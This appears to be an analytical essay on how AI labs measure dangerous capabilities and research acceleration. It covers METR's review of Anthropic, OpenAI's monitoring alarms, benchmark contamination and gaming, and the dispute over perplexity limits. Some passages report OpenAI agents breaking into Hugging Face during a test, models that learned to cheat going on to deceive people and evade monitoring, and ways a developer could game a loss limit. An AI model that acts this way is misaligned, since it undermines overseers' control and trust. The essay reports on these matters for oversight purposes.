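This is hard to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said that these models might already have crossed the threshold. A speed-up of 1.97 is no safer in practice than one of 2.03, so "about 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

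Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's own estimate. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's figure isn't quite equivalent to the one in Anthropic's policy, which compares current progress with progress made without much help from AI.

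An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it is not proof that progress has doubled or that it hasn't. The result of two solved tasks out of ten was inconclusive in the same way.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by applying the threshold if the company either observes the doubling or expects it. On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because it expected the doubling. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

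A company has good reason to act on an expected acceleration before benchmark scores confirm it. Scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them will notice an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that this had already happened to it. If a late warning is much worse than a false alarm, acting on weaker evidence makes sense.

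However, a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It is also unclear which forecast would serve Anthropic's interests, since investors might welcome news that research is speeding up, or they might worry about new restrictions.

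Anthropic had also revised the threshold in April and July. In July it decided that a steady overall rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress, and a steady rate might just stay steady. Changing a threshold while the evidence is coming in deserves some suspicion, as Pearson and Moul's regrouping of schoolboys showed. But Anthropic published the change with its reason, and four months later it declared the revised threshold met, so the revision didn't let it avoid an unwelcome finding for long.

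### A survey with no room for small risks

Douglas's point about earlier choices applies to an assessment that Anthropic published in February 2026. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

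METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey. One is that the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was practically zero. In the hacking example, a 40 percent chance of danger would justify holding the model back even if a missed danger were only twice as bad as a delay. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent.

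Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It didn't do the same for employees who had answered "Unlikely", so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) criticised this for counting a missing answer as a no.

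METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for other reasons. By then the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

### Who has to prove what

If a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In 2024 Anthropic's policy required the company to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. A developer that can't make that case has to take precautions, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic took such precautions in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

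Under the current rule for automated research, Anthropic determines whether the threshold has been met. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on its risk assessments. Because the rule uses the words "expect" and "plausible", they can act on incomplete evidence, but somebody has to argue that the company has met the threshold.

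Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop work. The company plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, carry out ambitious security research, and publish its findings for outside review. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to doing so alone, because if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It promises to delay development for lack of such an argument only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads all its competitors or when they all have strong safety measures. It says it would consider pausing in other situations.

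OpenAI puts more of the burden on whoever wants to continue developing or releasing a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability, and during development for a model at the "Critical" level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

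On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. It was still testing Astra and had not shown that the model was Critical, but it tightened security anyway and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for individual alarms. Automated monitors watch models during training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

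Under this presumption, monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers, and OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These measures are easier to justify after July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A false alarm wastes some hours of work, while missing a real problem could mean another break-in.

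The presumption also doesn't determine how much evidence is enough to resume work or release a model. OpenAI launched Astra in September, less than a month after saying it could not rule out the Critical level. Its framework allows this if safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently, but deciding what is sufficient requires the kind of judgement Rudner described, about how bad each possible error would be.

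## Who designs, funds and checks the tests

AI developers write their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. When the people who rely on a measure also control where others can criticise it, an honest mistake can go uncorrected for a long time, as one of Karl Pearson's did for 22 years.

### Pearson's chair and journals

Galton's bequest paid for the chair that Pearson took in 1911, and Edwards says it gave him immense authority as statistics developed in England. Pearson also edited *Biometrika*. In 1925 he founded *Annals of Eugenics*, because he thought research on what he called "racial problems in man" had no outlet, and he published his study of Jewish schoolchildren there. He had designed the study's intelligence scale, his laboratory had appointed its medical examiners, and he edited the journal. Delzell and Poliak doubt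 that anyone reviewed the paper before it appeared. They think a reviewer might have noticed that many of the children were probably siblings.

Editors also decide which criticisms their readers see. The note by Fisher that Pearson rejected in 1916 criticised a *Biometrika* contributor for estimating an unknown quantity by choosing the value that minimised chi-squared, Pearson's own measure. If Edwards is right that the rejection led to Fisher's major 1922 paper, which the Royal Society published, the rejection may have benefited statistics.

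As an editor, Pearson published some work he had no use for, such as Gosset's 1908 paper on small samples, even though his own laboratory worked with large ones. But critics of Pearson's methods had a better chance of being published by another editor.

### The chi-squared correction

Pearson's mistake was in how he converted chi-squared into a p-value. The conversion depends on how many of the counts in a table are free to vary. Pearson said that three of the four counts could vary in a two-by-two table with a fixed total. Fisher argued in 1922 that only one could, because the researcher calculates the expected counts from the table's row and column totals, and fixing those totals leaves only one count free.

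For the boys in Pearson's 1925 study, the two-by-two table of parents' literacy and teachers' grades has a chi-squared of about 5.0. With one degree of freedom, p is 0.03, as Delzell and Poliak report. With three, the number Pearson's rule gave, p would be 0.17, so the rule made real associations look like chance.

Fisher published his correction in the journal of the Royal Statistical Society, which had also published Yule's 1912 attack on the tetrachoric correlation and Keynes's review of the study of drinking parents. The Society had given Yule its gold medal in 1911, and in 1922 he supported Fisher with his own experiments. Pearson replied in *Biometrika*, comparing Fisher to Don Quixote and complaining that the Society's journal had given what he considered Fisher's error a wide circulation.

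Data from Pearson's own journal then counted against him. In 1925 his son Egon published the results of a large sampling experiment in *Biometrika*, and Fisher used them to construct 11,688 two-by-two tables in which any association was due to chance. The average chi-squared in such tables should equal the number of free counts. The statistician Alan Agresti recounts this in his textbook *Categorical Data Analysis* and gives the average as 1.00001.

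Published counts also made it possible to check the 1925 study. In April 2011 the successor to *Annals of Eugenics* put its first 29 years online for free, and Delzell and Poliak published their recalculation the following year, 87 years after the original and too late to help the families concerned. They could redo the analysis of parents' literacy because Pearson and Moul had printed the number of children in every cell. They could not redo many of the comparisons with non-Jewish children, because Pearson and Moul often gave only averages or percentiles, without sample sizes.

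### Paying for a benchmark, or trying it first

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch didn't disclose OpenAI's support for the benchmark until that day, and in January 2025 people learned that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder to be open.

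None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch said the company had agreed verbally not to. But a reader in December could not take the arrangement into account. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10 percent. This doesn't prove cheating either, because the released version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

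As a safeguard, Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model solves a quarter of such problems on average, its score on 50 of them would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the set could reveal wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage. But hundreds of new problems at this level are expensive, and a developer is an obvious customer for them. Without OpenAI's money, the benchmark might have been much smaller.

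Developers can also gain an advantage by trying a test repeatedly. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's voting data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30 percent.

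Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if every version is equally good. If 27 identical versions are each rated with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Collecting new votes on the winner would remove this error. The site's operators disputed some of the figures and said that developers who choose to submit fewer versions haven't been treated unfairly. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, so they had an interest too. Much of their argument was about public votes and simple arithmetic, so readers could judge it for themselves.

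### METR inside Anthropic

Some questions about AI can't be answered from public data. To find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

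In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed information, and whether its findings depended on it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

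This reason is plausible, since details of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same, which is the danger METR was there to assess. But those details are also valuable trade secrets, and a company worried only about competitors would redact much the same passages, so outsiders cannot tell how much each concern mattered.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 across all developers' models, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone. METR suggested that this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its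 models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

An outside blogger, nostalgebraist, soon proposed another cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he used public scores to argue that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later, so it may just have adopted the same kind of training later. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The public scores are enough to raise this objection, but settling it would probably require internal data on what Anthropic changed and when.

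People are already relying on the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Those people have to trust METR's judgement in a way that readers of Pearson and Moul's literacy table don't have to trust Pearson's.

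Still, an assessment with redactions is much better than none. As Brinsa describes, METR could calculate its figure of 1.97 only because it had read the private version of Anthropic's August report. But METR's access depends on invitations, which could make an evaluator reluctant to offend the company that invites it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Several evaluators would be harder to influence than one. Anthropic could also publish the redacted evidence after a few years, when it would be of little use to competitors.

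### Publishing the answer to every question

For ordinary benchmarks, the equivalent of Pearson and Moul's table is a record of each model's answer to each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that testers publish the questions, the exact test conditions, the models' answers and the score for each answer, whenever law and ethics allow. Every test run already produces this information, but testers usually discard it after calculating the total score.

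The paper compares the scores of 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with those of 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. The newer models scored much higher despite the harder questions. They may have been more capable, or they may have seen some of the questions in training, which researchers call contamination. The total scores don't show which explanation is correct.

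Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark's questions and can solve 60 percent of the rest by itself. It will score 68 percent overall. If investigators know which questions have appeared on the web, they can score those separately and will find that the model gets 100 percent on them and 60 percent on the others. They could not detect this gap from the total alone.

But publishing the questions also makes contamination more likely, because the next model's training data may include them. This is the best argument for keeping tests secret, and it is stronger for a benchmark as expensive as FrontierMath. According to the proposal, the problem is manageable, and shared records would track where each question has been used and whether it has leaked.

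Testers can also release old questions when they replace them, or publish each model's passes and failures while withholding the wording of the questions. The audit of HarmBench by Stewart and colleagues mostly required data on which models had passed which requests, and whether each request was direct, part of a scenario or about copyright. A tester could publish those data without revealing any questions. Whoever holds the secret wording should preferably not be a company whose models take the test.

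### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to disagree publicly about a measure that could affect how fast both develop AI. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the log-loss from the HarmBench audit applied to tokens, with p as the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41 percent for that token, and a loss of 0.70 to 50 percent.

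Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage, and that later techniques mainly put it to use. Surprising new abilities have tended to appear as loss falls, and he expects more of them when it reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor what models do. Developers can also measure loss in the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

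OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

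Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought that, as the basis for a limit, loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

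### Whether the objections hold

The evidence that loss misses a lot is strong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese blog post, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), gives more of the figures.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score (AECI) |
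|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by this index. The size of the gap depends on the index, since reinforcement learning may improve benchmark scores more than it improves other work. But Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal, so both sides accept that the limit can miss capability gained that way.

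Loss is also easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite and it passes any lower limit on loss. An auditor would notice that, but a developer could be subtler. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 learns to give a probability of one in a million to a kind of token that makes up 1 percent of the text. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to 0.83.

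That would hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Even honest developers can get different figures for equally good models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

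The effect on reinforcement learning is harder to predict. If a limit stops companies from improving pretraining, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning. That would be a safety problem as well as a loophole, because a model that learns to earn rewards may learn to cheat for them. The Chinese post cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. However, companies already have strong reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, so the limit might not lead them to do much more.

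Larsen and colleagues worry that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then improve their models very quickly once somebody lifted or broke it. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, because it would gain time and developers could amend it as its faults became clear.

### What each company stands to gain

A limit on loss has some advantages for OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, where the limit wouldn't apply. OpenAI also said that pausing work on its most capable models in September did real harm to its competitive position, and a shared limit would hold back its rivals in a similar way. The company measured its losses on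 a small set of its own code, so outsiders can't check them.

Other facts suggest that the proposal isn't simply self-serving. OpenAI's pretraining has improved rapidly in 2026, so a limit would now restrict its own models, and OpenAI revealed its progress to competitors by publishing the figures.

A per-token limit would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Anthropic also maintains AECI, the index that makes loss look inadequate, and would have more influence over a limit based on AECI. But Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning applies to Anthropic too. According to the Chinese post, its Claude Sonnet models' scores rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, with almost no change in loss.

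These interests are a reason to check each company's arguments, and outsiders have checked several. Larsen et al. and Mowshowitz, who don't sell AI models, also concluded that loss doesn't account for later training and that a developer could distort it or struggle to compare it with a rival's. Kaplan's main objections therefore don't depend on Anthropic's interests. They are also easier to discuss now that both companies have published figures. Four days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish figures and complained that it had not named a concrete alternative.

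Part of the disagreement is about which danger to measure. Pachocki wants to anticipate new abilities, while Kaplan wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. For Kaplan's purpose, measuring how much of the research AI is doing and how well people supervise it may be more useful. Anthropic's proposed measurements cover both, along with how the company divides its computing power. Lorica also thinks AI's share of the work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

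Developers know their systems best, and only they can measure loss after pretraining, because they usually release models only after further training. But someone else could choose the text and certify the result. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all the leading companies. Auditors would read the training methods and data to look for tricks, and try to recover any deliberately hidden abilities by training the model. They would need access much like METR's at Anthropic, and permission to publish enough of their findings for others to check them.
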